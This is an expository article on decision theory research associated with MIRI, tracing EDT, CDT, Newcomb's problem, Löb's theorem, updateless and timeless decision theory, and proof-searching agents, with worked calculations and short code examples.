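# Decision theory at MIRI, from proof-based agents to embedded agency

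## The problem of choosing when the choice is part of the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli. Under its central rule, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Most decision theorists accept this calculation, but since the late 1960s they have disagreed about which probabilities to use when an agent's choice is a sign of something good or bad that the choice does not cause.

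From about 2009 to 2018, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and on the internet forums around it worked on a form of this dispute in which the agent is a computer program. MIRI, based in Berkeley, California, is concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Its researchers wanted a definition of the best decision that would hold in situations nobody had tested. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to write programs that look for it.

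### Outcomes as a function of actions

A chess program can choose a move by trying each legal one on a board in its memory and scoring the resulting position. Most of decision theory and artificial intelligence follows the same pattern, in which an agent has a set of actions and a function f that scores each one, and computes arg max f(a), the action with the highest score. This works for a chess program because it is outside the game, so it can treat its moves as inputs and try any of them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent in this position Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on.

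Suppose the world is a program U that takes no input and prints a number measuring how well things went. U contains the agent, a program A, and uses whatever A returns. Both programs are deterministic, so A returns one particular action, say "left", and U prints one particular number, say 7. This gives us a single pair of action and score, not a function from actions to scores. If we ask what U would have printed if A had returned "right", we are asking about an event that, given the code, could not occur.

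A programmer might try to find the result of choosing "right" by replacing the call to A in U's code with "right" and running the edited program. This works if A's output enters the world at one known place, but in general it need not. U might also contain a second copy of A, a program in a different language that always gives the same answer as A, or a person who has read A's code and acted on what she learned. Each choice about which of these the edit should also change gives a different f, and U's code doesn't determine which f is right.

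Even listing an agent's possible actions can be difficult. Soares and Fallenstein cite a genetic algorithm that Bird and Layzell ran in 2002 to evolve an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which a designer would probably not have listed among its possible outputs. Soares and Fallenstein set that problem aside and ask how to score the actions on a given list. Scoring an action requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something false were true. Philosophers have two standard methods for constructing counterfactuals.

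### Evidential and causal decision theory

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this bad argument because the mistake in it is instructive: studying makes passing more likely, so the probability of each outcome has to depend on the act. Write Sᵢ for the possible states of the world, u for utility and Pr for probability. The expected utility of an act a is then

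EU(a) = Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ if a) · u(a & Sᵢ)

and the whole dispute is about the word "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ | a) · u(a & Sᵢ), where Pr(S | a) = Pr(S & a) / Pr(a).

An EDT agent judges an action a by how good the news would be if it learned that it had done a. This gives the right answer for the student. But conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads has reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

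Causal decision theory (CDT) reads "if" causally. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter of 1972, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978, the agent uses the probability of a conditional sentence, "if I were to do a, then S would obtain", with the understanding that such sentences track causes. David Lewis's version of 1981 avoids these sentences. It takes the possible ways Kᵢ in which the things the agent cares about might depend causally on its acts, and keeps their probabilities the same whichever act is under consideration:

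EU(a) = Σᵢ Pr(Kᵢ) · u(a & Kᵢ).

Computer scientists know the same idea from Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which represent the world as a network of nodes with arrows from causes to effects. To see what an action a would change, you cut every arrow that leads into the node for the agent's action, set that node to a, and work out the effects downstream, leaving everything upstream as it was.

The two theories give the same advice whenever an act is correlated only with what it causes. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing,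 and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor a record of 99% correct predictions. Suppose that the rate holds for both choices and that utility is simply money. An agent that follows EDT then computes

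- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and takes one box. The predictor need not be nearly so good. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

An agent that follows CDT treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Let q be its probability that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The agent therefore takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

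The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure and no mysterious predictor. Two identical deterministic programs play once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its twin's:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
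| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For an agent that follows EDT, its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the twin cooperates, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and it cooperates. An agent that follows CDT assigns the twin a fixed probability p of cooperating, because its own choice cannot affect the twin's. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in the role of the prediction. The twin need not be a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein note that cooperation still looks prudent against an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time, since conditional probabilities make cooperating worth 1.8 and defecting worth 1.2.

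A Newcomblike problem is one in which something else in the world copies, predicts or resembles the agent's decision without being caused by it.

### What the dispute is about

The main argument for one-boxing and for cooperating with a twin is that agents who do so end up richer. An older argument appeals to symmetry. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's version, which compares two rational players to two good students calculating the same sum. Like the students, the players will reach the same answer, so each should ask which shared answer is better.

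Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers are richer but deny that this makes them rational. In their view, Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can even allow that a rational person who saw the problem coming would train herself to be a one-boxer, though the one-boxing would still be a mistake. Howard Sobel held that two-boxing is rational even with a perfect predictor, because the agent who takes the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

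In that last claim, "would have done better" is a counterfactual, and with a perfect predictor it describes a case in which the predictor is wrong. When Sobel's opponents imagine a different act, they keep the prediction tied to it, and Sobel does not. Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about which facts to carry over into the imagined case, the same question that arose earlier about editing U.

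EDT also has trouble with the medical versions of Newcomb's problem, in which some condition causes both an illness and a taste for a pleasant, harmless habit. People with the habit tend to be ill, so taking it up would be evidence of illness. An agent that relies on the raw correlation therefore abstains, giving up the pleasure without becoming any healthier.

The distinction between a rational act and a rational disposition matters less to a programmer than to a philosopher judging a person, because the program is the disposition and the act is whatever the program returns. Soares and Fallenstein grant that a designer who could alter one of the twins after the copying should make it defect. But a designer whose program will meet an exact copy of itself should not have it follow CDT. This explains why MIRI's researchers were dissatisfied with CDT from the start, though it does not refute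 the two-boxer, who was answering a question about the act alone.

Soares and Fallenstein also raised a problem with both theories that philosophers had mostly not discussed. Suppose that the agent knows its own code and works out, before acting, that it will defect. The probability that it cooperates is now zero, so EDT's formula for the value of cooperating contains the fraction 0/0, and the theory assigns no value to the action not taken. One can keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, but then something has to give it a small chance of acting otherwise. They imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and should pay to have itself reset, which makes the best action look bad for a reason unrelated to its merits.

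CDT never divides by zero, because it sets the action by intervention. In the twin case, though, it sets one copy's action and leaves the other's unchanged, so it evaluates an impossible world in which the same computation gives two different results on the same input. Impossible worlds arise even with a single copy. If A is a deterministic program that returns "defect", then "A returns 'cooperate'" is mathematically false, like "7 is even". A counterfactual whose assumption contradicts logic or mathematics is called a logical counterfactual, and a program that knows its own code needs one for every action except the one it takes.

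### Proofs about programs

To study such assumptions exactly, MIRI's researchers used mathematical logic, especially a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces an expository note by Patrick LaVictoire on why the institute's papers cite the theorem so often. His short answer is that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

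A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a machine can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. Most of this work uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover "the next number", addition, multiplication and proof by induction. "PA ⊢ P" means that PA proves the sentence P. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

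PA is a theory of numbers, but numbers can encode formulas, programs and proofs, much as a file on a disk is one long number. "Program A returns 'defect'" therefore translates into a sentence of arithmetic, and if the sentence is true, PA proves it, because a step-by-step record of the run serves as a proof. "Some number encodes a PA proof of P" is also a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate □P. This is easy to confuse with "PA ⊢ P", but □P is a formula within PA, which PA may or may not prove, while "PA ⊢ P" is a statement about PA made from outside.

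The "if" of formal logic, the arrow in P → Q, does not supply the missing counterfactuals. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P is false, P → Q is true for every Q. By the related principle of explosion, a theory that proves both P and not-P proves everything. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and since not-P also holds, Q follows.

This is awkward for an agent. Suppose A returns "defect". PA proves that it does, so PA also proves both "if A returns 'cooperate', then U prints 0" and "if A returns 'cooperate', then U prints 1,000,000". Both theorems are correct, but neither shows whether cooperating would have been a good idea. The problem is easy to miss in English because "if" often has a counterfactual meaning that the arrow lacks.

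### How a program can refer to itself

An agent that reasons about its own output needs some way to mention its own code. It may seem that a program cannot contain its full source text, since the text would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end. The way round this is called quining. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, show it with two lines of Python that print exactly themselves:

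```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The string T is a template for the whole program, with a hole, marked %s, where T itself goes. The second line puts a quoted copy of T into the hole. This avoids an infinite regress because the program uses T twice, once as the template and once as the text inserted into it. A longer program can construct its own source in the same way and then use it for something other than printing. This lets the agent A refer to the world U while U refers to A.

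A program that has its own source code can't find out what it will do by running that code, because the copy would run another copy, and so on without any of them returning. A proof can establish what a computation returns without running it, which is one reason MIRI's agents search for proofs.

Sentences can refer to themselves by the same trick. By the diagonal lemma, for any property C expressible in arithmetic there is a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), where ⌜B⌝ is the code number of B. In words, PA proves that B is equivalent to "B has property C". Barasz and colleagues informally use "quining" for both this lemma and Kleene's recursion theorem, its counterpart for programs.

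### Löb's theorem

Everyone who trusts PA believes that if PA proves a sentence, the sentence is true. One would expect PA to be able to prove as much, at least for one sentence at a time: □P → P. Löb's theorem is that it can do so only where the assurance is worthless:

**If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.**

The idea of the proof comes from a paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot define its own notion of truth. It can define provability, though, so "If this sentence is provable, then P" can be written as a sentence of PA.

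The proof needs three facts about the box, which Löb himself isolated:

- (a) If PA ⊢ X, then PA ⊢ □X.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- (c) PA ⊢ □X → □□X.

Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). Then:

1. PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)), by (a), from one half of the equivalence.
2. PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), by (b), used twice.
3. PA ⊢ □L → □□L, by (c).
4. PA ⊢ □L → □P, from 2 and 3.
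5. PA ⊢ □L → P, from 4 and the assumption that PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. PA ⊢ L, because line 5 is what L is equivalent to.
7. PA ⊢ □L, by (a).
8. PA ⊢ P, from 5 and 7.

Only line 5 uses the assumption about P. PA can also carry out the whole argument about itself, which gives the formal version □(□P → P) → □P.

When P is "2 + 2 = 5", Löb's theorem implies that if PA could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. LaVictoire explains in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* that, because 2 + 2 = 5 is refutable, this conditional amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable", which is a way of stating that PA is consistent. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding the consistency of PA as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, PA+1, but PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency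 either.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence equivalent to "I am provable" is provable. Gödel had shown that a sentence equivalent to "I am not provable" is true and unprovable, but Henkin's sentence seemed as if it could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb's theorem implies that it is true and provable. If PA ⊢ B ↔ □B, then PA ⊢ □B → B, and so PA ⊢ B, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out.

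The program counterpart of Henkin's sentence searches through all PA proofs, one after another, for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. From the code alone, PA proves that if there is such a proof, the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns 1, so the search finds a proof and the program returns 1. By the same argument, replacing every 1 in the code with a 2 makes the program return 2. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the program acts on it. The same effect can harm an agent that compares its options by searching for proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent takes a five-dollar bill instead of a ten because it has found a valid proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing.

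## 2009 to 2010: updateless decision theory

The proof-searching agents grew out of a proposal by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. He published it as *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum that the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. Yudkowsky had been hinting at a theory of his own for some time, but Dai doubted it would appear soon, so he assembled one from ideas already circulating on the forum and a few of his own. The post contains no proofs and does not yet use the name updateless decision theory (UDT).

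### World-programs and their histories

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S. S has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. Running S can't show what it should return, because the question is what S should be. So S considers what would follow if, given X, it returned Y rather than some other string.

Any program that calls S on X receives Y, and someone who knows that program can trace what happens next. If a program calls a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same answer as S, the choice of Y affects it less directly, by fixing what S′ returns. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, so preferences about the world become preferences about how that program runs.

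An agent may not know which program its universe is. Dai therefore gives S a list of programs P₁, P₂, … and a utility function U over vectors ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where each Eᵢ is an execution history of Pᵢ, a full record of one way it might run. For every possible output Y, a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies a probability distribution Pr_Y over these vectors. S returns the Y that maximises

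Σ Pr_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩).

If the agent's preferences about one program's history do not depend on what happens in the other programs, U splits into a weight for each program and a utility for that program's history. The weights then serve as a prior, the probabilities the agent assigns before it observes anything.

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the world-program calls S twice on the same input. Both calls return the same move, so S compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection and chooses to cooperate. When S evaluates a different output, it also changes everything in the world-program that depends logically on that output. The mathematical intuition subroutine must determine which parts those are.

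### Deciding without updating

One could accept this treatment of choice but reject the other half of Dai's proposal, which concerns evidence. Soares and Fallenstein later discussed the two halves under separate names, "logical counterfactuals" and "policy selection".

An ordinary Bayesian agent that learns a fact sets the probability of every world that contradicts it to zero and scales up the rest. S instead keeps its original probabilities and uses X only to find where the world-programs call S with X. If a program never makes that call and doesn't depend on S's answer to X in some other way, it runs identically whatever Y is. Such a program adds the same amount to the value of every option, so S can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

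Usually this comes to the same thing as updating. In one of Dai's examples, balls leave an urn one at a time and S must state a probability q that the next is red, for which it receives a logarithmic score. The urn starts with five red and five white. Suppose that after some draws r of the n remaining balls are red. S's answer to that particular history matters only in the orderings that begin with it, and in a fraction r/n of those the next ball is red. So S maximises

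(r/n) log q + (1 − r/n) log(1 − q),

which peaks at q = r/n. After a single red ball S answers 4/9, exactly as a Bayesian would.

The two methods come apart when something outside the observed situation depends on what the agent does inside it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had described such a case in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor that the agent knows to be honest and reliable, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent knew nothing of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

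Judged from before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being one that refuses is worth nothing. Judged from after it, paying costs $100 and buys nothing. Dai wrote the game as a short program. With the coin the same way round as in Nesov's version, it comes to this:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
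        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

S gives the two runs equal weight. If the predictor is right, paying leaves the runs with $0 and $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves both with $100, so S pays. If the predictor is right only with probability a, whatever the agent does, paying is still better whenever 10,000(2a − 1) > 100, or when a is above 50.5%.

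Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, because they have already set the probability of heads to zero when they compare their options. But both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page, says there is a practical reason to avoid it in an AI, because a system that disagrees with its own future choices has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

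The case for paying begins from this inconsistency. Nesov notes that an agent warned in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to pay. An agent that would sign agrees that paying is the better plan, so needing a contract to carry it out seems like a defect in its reasoning. In another version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is now certain to gain $9,900, while one that never pays gets nothing. This version avoids the objection that the reward exists only in a world that didn't happen.

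In Nesov's original game, though, the benefit exists only in the counterfactual where the coin landed heads. He specifies that the coin is deterministic, so there are hardly any parallel branches in which it landed heads, and that the deal will not recur. He ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. Someone building an agent would certainly want it to pay. Whether that makes paying rational for someone who has already seen tails depends on the same dispute about acts and dispositions that divides people over Newcomb's problem. One commenter proposed a harsher version, in which Omega would have explained how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed heads but now asks you to murder 15 people, and at least one reader accepted even that.

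A more technical objection involves "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A disposition to pay is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and a disposition to refuse is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega is the one that turned up, since it judges its options from the prior, before either has appeared. Whether it pays depends on how much weight the prior gives to each, which Nesov's story doesn't specify. It also depends on the prior for the coin. If the agent's prior already made tails certain, UDT would refuse too.

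In Dai's formalism, the agent pays because its utility function covers both runs of P. These preferences are consistent, but the formalism does not show that an agent ought to care about the run it is not in, so it gives someone who cares only about the actual world no reason to change their preferences.

### From actions to policies

In February 2010 Dai reported a problem that his own algorithm got wrong. Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing.

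The copy that receives "1" asks what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Suppose it implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so the copies always match and every option looks worthless. Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, and S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options then look equally good, so the copy might as well choose A. The other copy goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

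Dai's repair was to set the input aside. The revised algorithm, UDT1.1, first compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs, and only then looks up its own input in the best one. There are four mappings here:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two rows tie for best, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

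A mapping of this kind is a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. For each policy f the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the vectors of execution histories and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if S implements f. It finds the best policy f\* and, on receiving X, returns f\*(X). X appears nowhere in the sum, so the agent could do the whole calculation before observing anything and never repeat it. The price is the size of the search. An agent with 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs has over a million policies to compare.

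Later MIRI texts used other examples, including blackmail and a card game, to argue for choosing policies. Dai drew a more pessimistic lesson from his own example, where the repair works because the copies share their code and preferences. He suspected that attention to logical correlations would not be enough to produce a "good and fair" outcome for agents that differ in code or preferences, since it had failed even with an agent and its copy.

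The original algorithm could still have led both copies to choose correctly if its mathematical intuition subroutine had predicted that copy 2 would choose B whatever copy 1 did, and that copy 1 would choose A whatever copy 2 did. But then the subroutine would have solved the problem before the algorithm applied its decision rule.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky responded to Dai within a week in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and set out his timeless decision theory (TDT) at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). TDT keeps Pearl's causal graphs but changes which node the agent sets.

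Yudkowsky starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You know exactly how each is built and what state it is in, but you haven't done the multiplication. By the standard rules for causal graphs, once you know everything that led up to the two displays, seeing one should give you no further information about the other. Yet if you learn that the Mars display shows 56,088, you conclude that the Venus display does too. Yudkowsky infers that the graph needs another node for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each calculator that carries it out.

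An agent's decision is also the result of a computation. In Newcomb's problem the node for that result has an arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. CDT cuts the arrows into the act and sets the act alone. TDT sets the node for the computation, and both the act and the prediction change with it:

EU(a) = Σ_O Pr(O if this computation yields a, given the rest of what the agent knows) · u(O).

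The agent takes one box, but unlike an EDT agent, it also chooses correctly in the medical versions of the problem. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, against which gum slightly protects. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. The agent chews because the causal graph has no arrow from its computation to the gene.

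Yudkowsky offers a test that defenders of CDT can accept and that separates Newcomb's problem from the gum problem, which two-boxers have often treated as the same. A CDT agent that foresees Newcomb's problem would bind itself to take one box, as defenders of CDT already allow, but would see no reason to bind itself to give up gum. He also argues that CDT and EDT agents that can rewrite themselves would choose to imitate TDT on a large class of problems.

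TDT fails a similar test in the counterfactual mugging. Its formula includes everything the agent knows, and after the toss the agent knows that the coin landed tails. No setting of the computation node can then win the $10,000, so an agent following the formula as written refuses to pay. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, however, lists TDT's answer as undefined. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. Yudkowsky conceded in 2009 that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem he had not.

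| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Updates on evidence | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | its evidence | yes | one box | refuses |
| CDT | its physical act | yes | two boxes | refuses |
| TDT | the output of its computation | yes | one box | refuses |
| UDT | the output of its computation | no | one box | pays |

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, is a descendant of both TDT and UDT.

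Philosophers had worked on parts of this before, and some reached similar views soon afterwards. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who share the disposition, and to act on it when the time comes. Edward McClennen analysed games in which the second player loses by being free to choose its best reply, because the first player foresees that reply and makes a defensive move that leaves both worse off. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, which is close to Dai's position on evidence. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that even a causal decision theorist should take one box, once the causal model includes the agent's own decision-making. A comment under Nesov's post quotes a report from 2007 that Joshua Von Korff had come up with a case similar to the mugging.

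### Dai's later doubts

In September 2023 Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new puzzles than by presenting functional decision theory as a clear advance. He soon partly withdrew this criticism because he remembered reading drafts without objecting. He explained that UDT had looked like an advance in the early days because it dealt with several problems at once and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

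Among the problems it seemed to solve was the one that had first drawn him in, anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe when you might be any of several observers. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes someone who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday and puts Dai's answer in one line: "You're all your copies at once." Suppose a fair coin decides whether you wake once (heads) or twice with no memory of the first time (tails), and at each waking you may pay x for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. A policy of buying is worth

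0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so you should buy at any price below two-thirds of a dollar. If you care about your average gain per waking and not the total, the limit drops to half a dollar. The old dispute about whether the probability of tails is two-thirds or one-half has become a question about what you want. In 2023 Dai wondered whether this was right or merely sidestepped the problem, and where such preferences were supposed to come from.

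He had a related worry about selfishness. UDT's utility function takes execution histories as input, and a history contains no marker for "me", but people do seem to care about themselves in particular. A selfish person about to be copied cares about both future copies, but afterwards each copy cares only about itself, so the original would want to change what the copies will value. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent has no selfish values.

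Games with other agents create a different difficulty, because a CDT program can do better than a TDT program would in its place. A comment under Yudkowsky's 2009 post describes a case with two TDT programs and a third program submitted by a player. Omega pairs programs at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, and the TDT programs know what the player submitted but not whom they are facing. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other program gets 0. If the player submits a CDT program, which always defects, each TDT program has an even chance of meeting the other TDT program. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 to the TDT programs, and defecting is worth 1. They cooperate, so the CDT program gets 6, whereas a third TDT program would have gotten 5.

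Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which other agents respond to what the agent decides, whereas here they respond to how its decision depends on theirs. In 2023 another commenter found the case unremarkable, because an agent always benefits from being mistaken for someone's twin. That may explain the result, but it doesn't give the CDT agent a reason to switch theories, and Dai still considered the case open.

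### What follows from "this program outputs a"

The last item on Dai's list is how to define the logical conditionals or counterfactuals that a theory like his requires. In 2009 he left this to the mathematical intuition subroutine. That subroutine supplied the crucial step in every example, which was that the twin's move changes with the agent's, or that Omega's prediction changes with S's answer to tails.

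For each output Y, the subroutine must compute how the world-programs would run if S returned Y. All but one of these assumptions are logical counterfactuals. If the subroutine already assigned probability 1 to S's actual output, conditioning on any other output would require dividing by zero, as in EDT. Leaving the output uncertain avoids this problem but can still lead to errors. For example, if the subroutine is given that S always picks the option with the highest utility, then assuming S picks Y implies that Y has the highest utility, so each option looks best when S evaluates it.

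It must also distinguish dependence from coincidence. If an unrelated program happens to return "pay", S should not treat that program's output as changing when S considers refusing. But both outputs are mathematical facts, and it is unclear what would make one depend on the other. Yudkowsky's graphs represent such dependence with arrows, and he acknowledged that he had no complete account of how to draw them when one computation reasons abstractly about another.

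Dai called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and described even the use of expected utility there as a temporary placeholder. Soares and Fallenstein later examined two approaches to this problem in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. One uses graphical models, as Yudkowsky had. In the other, the agent searches for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs.

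## 2010 to 2014: agents that choose by searching for proofs

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who took part in the same discussions as Dai and Nesov, proposed that formal proofs could do the work of Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) sets the problem up as two Python functions. `world()` returns a utility and calls `agent()` along the way. `agent()` returns an action and has the source code of both functions. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

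```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent goes through every proof up to some fixed length and notes each theorem of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". It then picks the theorem with the largest u and returns the a in that theorem.

The agent can easily prove that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000, because both theorems follow from the code of `world()` alone. If it finds no such theorem with a larger number, it returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

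If PA is sound, the agent can't find such a theorem. This needs an argument because the "if" is the logical arrow, which makes any statement with a false premise true, and the premise about the untaken action is false. Suppose the agent found a proof of "if `agent()` returns 2, then `world()` returns 5,000,000". That would be the largest number, so the agent would return 2. The premise would then be true, but `world()` would return 1,000, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent makes the premise of whichever theorem it acts on true, so it gets the utility in that theorem.

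A full record of the agent's run would prove any claim about what follows from returning 2, but the record includes the whole search, so it is longer than any proof the agent looks at.

A reader of the post objected that the agent could put 1 and then 2 in place of `agent()` and run `world()` each time. That would work for this program, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would miss a twin whose code had been rewritten. If PA can prove that the twin always returns the same action as the agent, it can also prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and nobody has to tell the agent where its twin is. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* describes such an agent as controlling a program that has no inputs. The reference page *Ambient decision theory* uses that name for versions of UDT that replace Dai's subroutine with first-order logic, the kind of logic PA uses.

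### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein later gave a tidier version of proof-based UDT. It takes a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":
            return a
return the first action on the list
```

The agent can choose a policy by searching over policies instead of actions. In the counterfactual mugging, if U is the average payoff over the two coin outcomes, the search reaches the higher average first and returns the policy of paying.

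No ordinary program can run this search, because a program that has not yet found a proof can't determine whether to keep looking. The algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop. A search for a proof of a sentence stops exactly when the sentence has a proof, so the agent can use the oracle to determine what PA proves. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical method of finding it.

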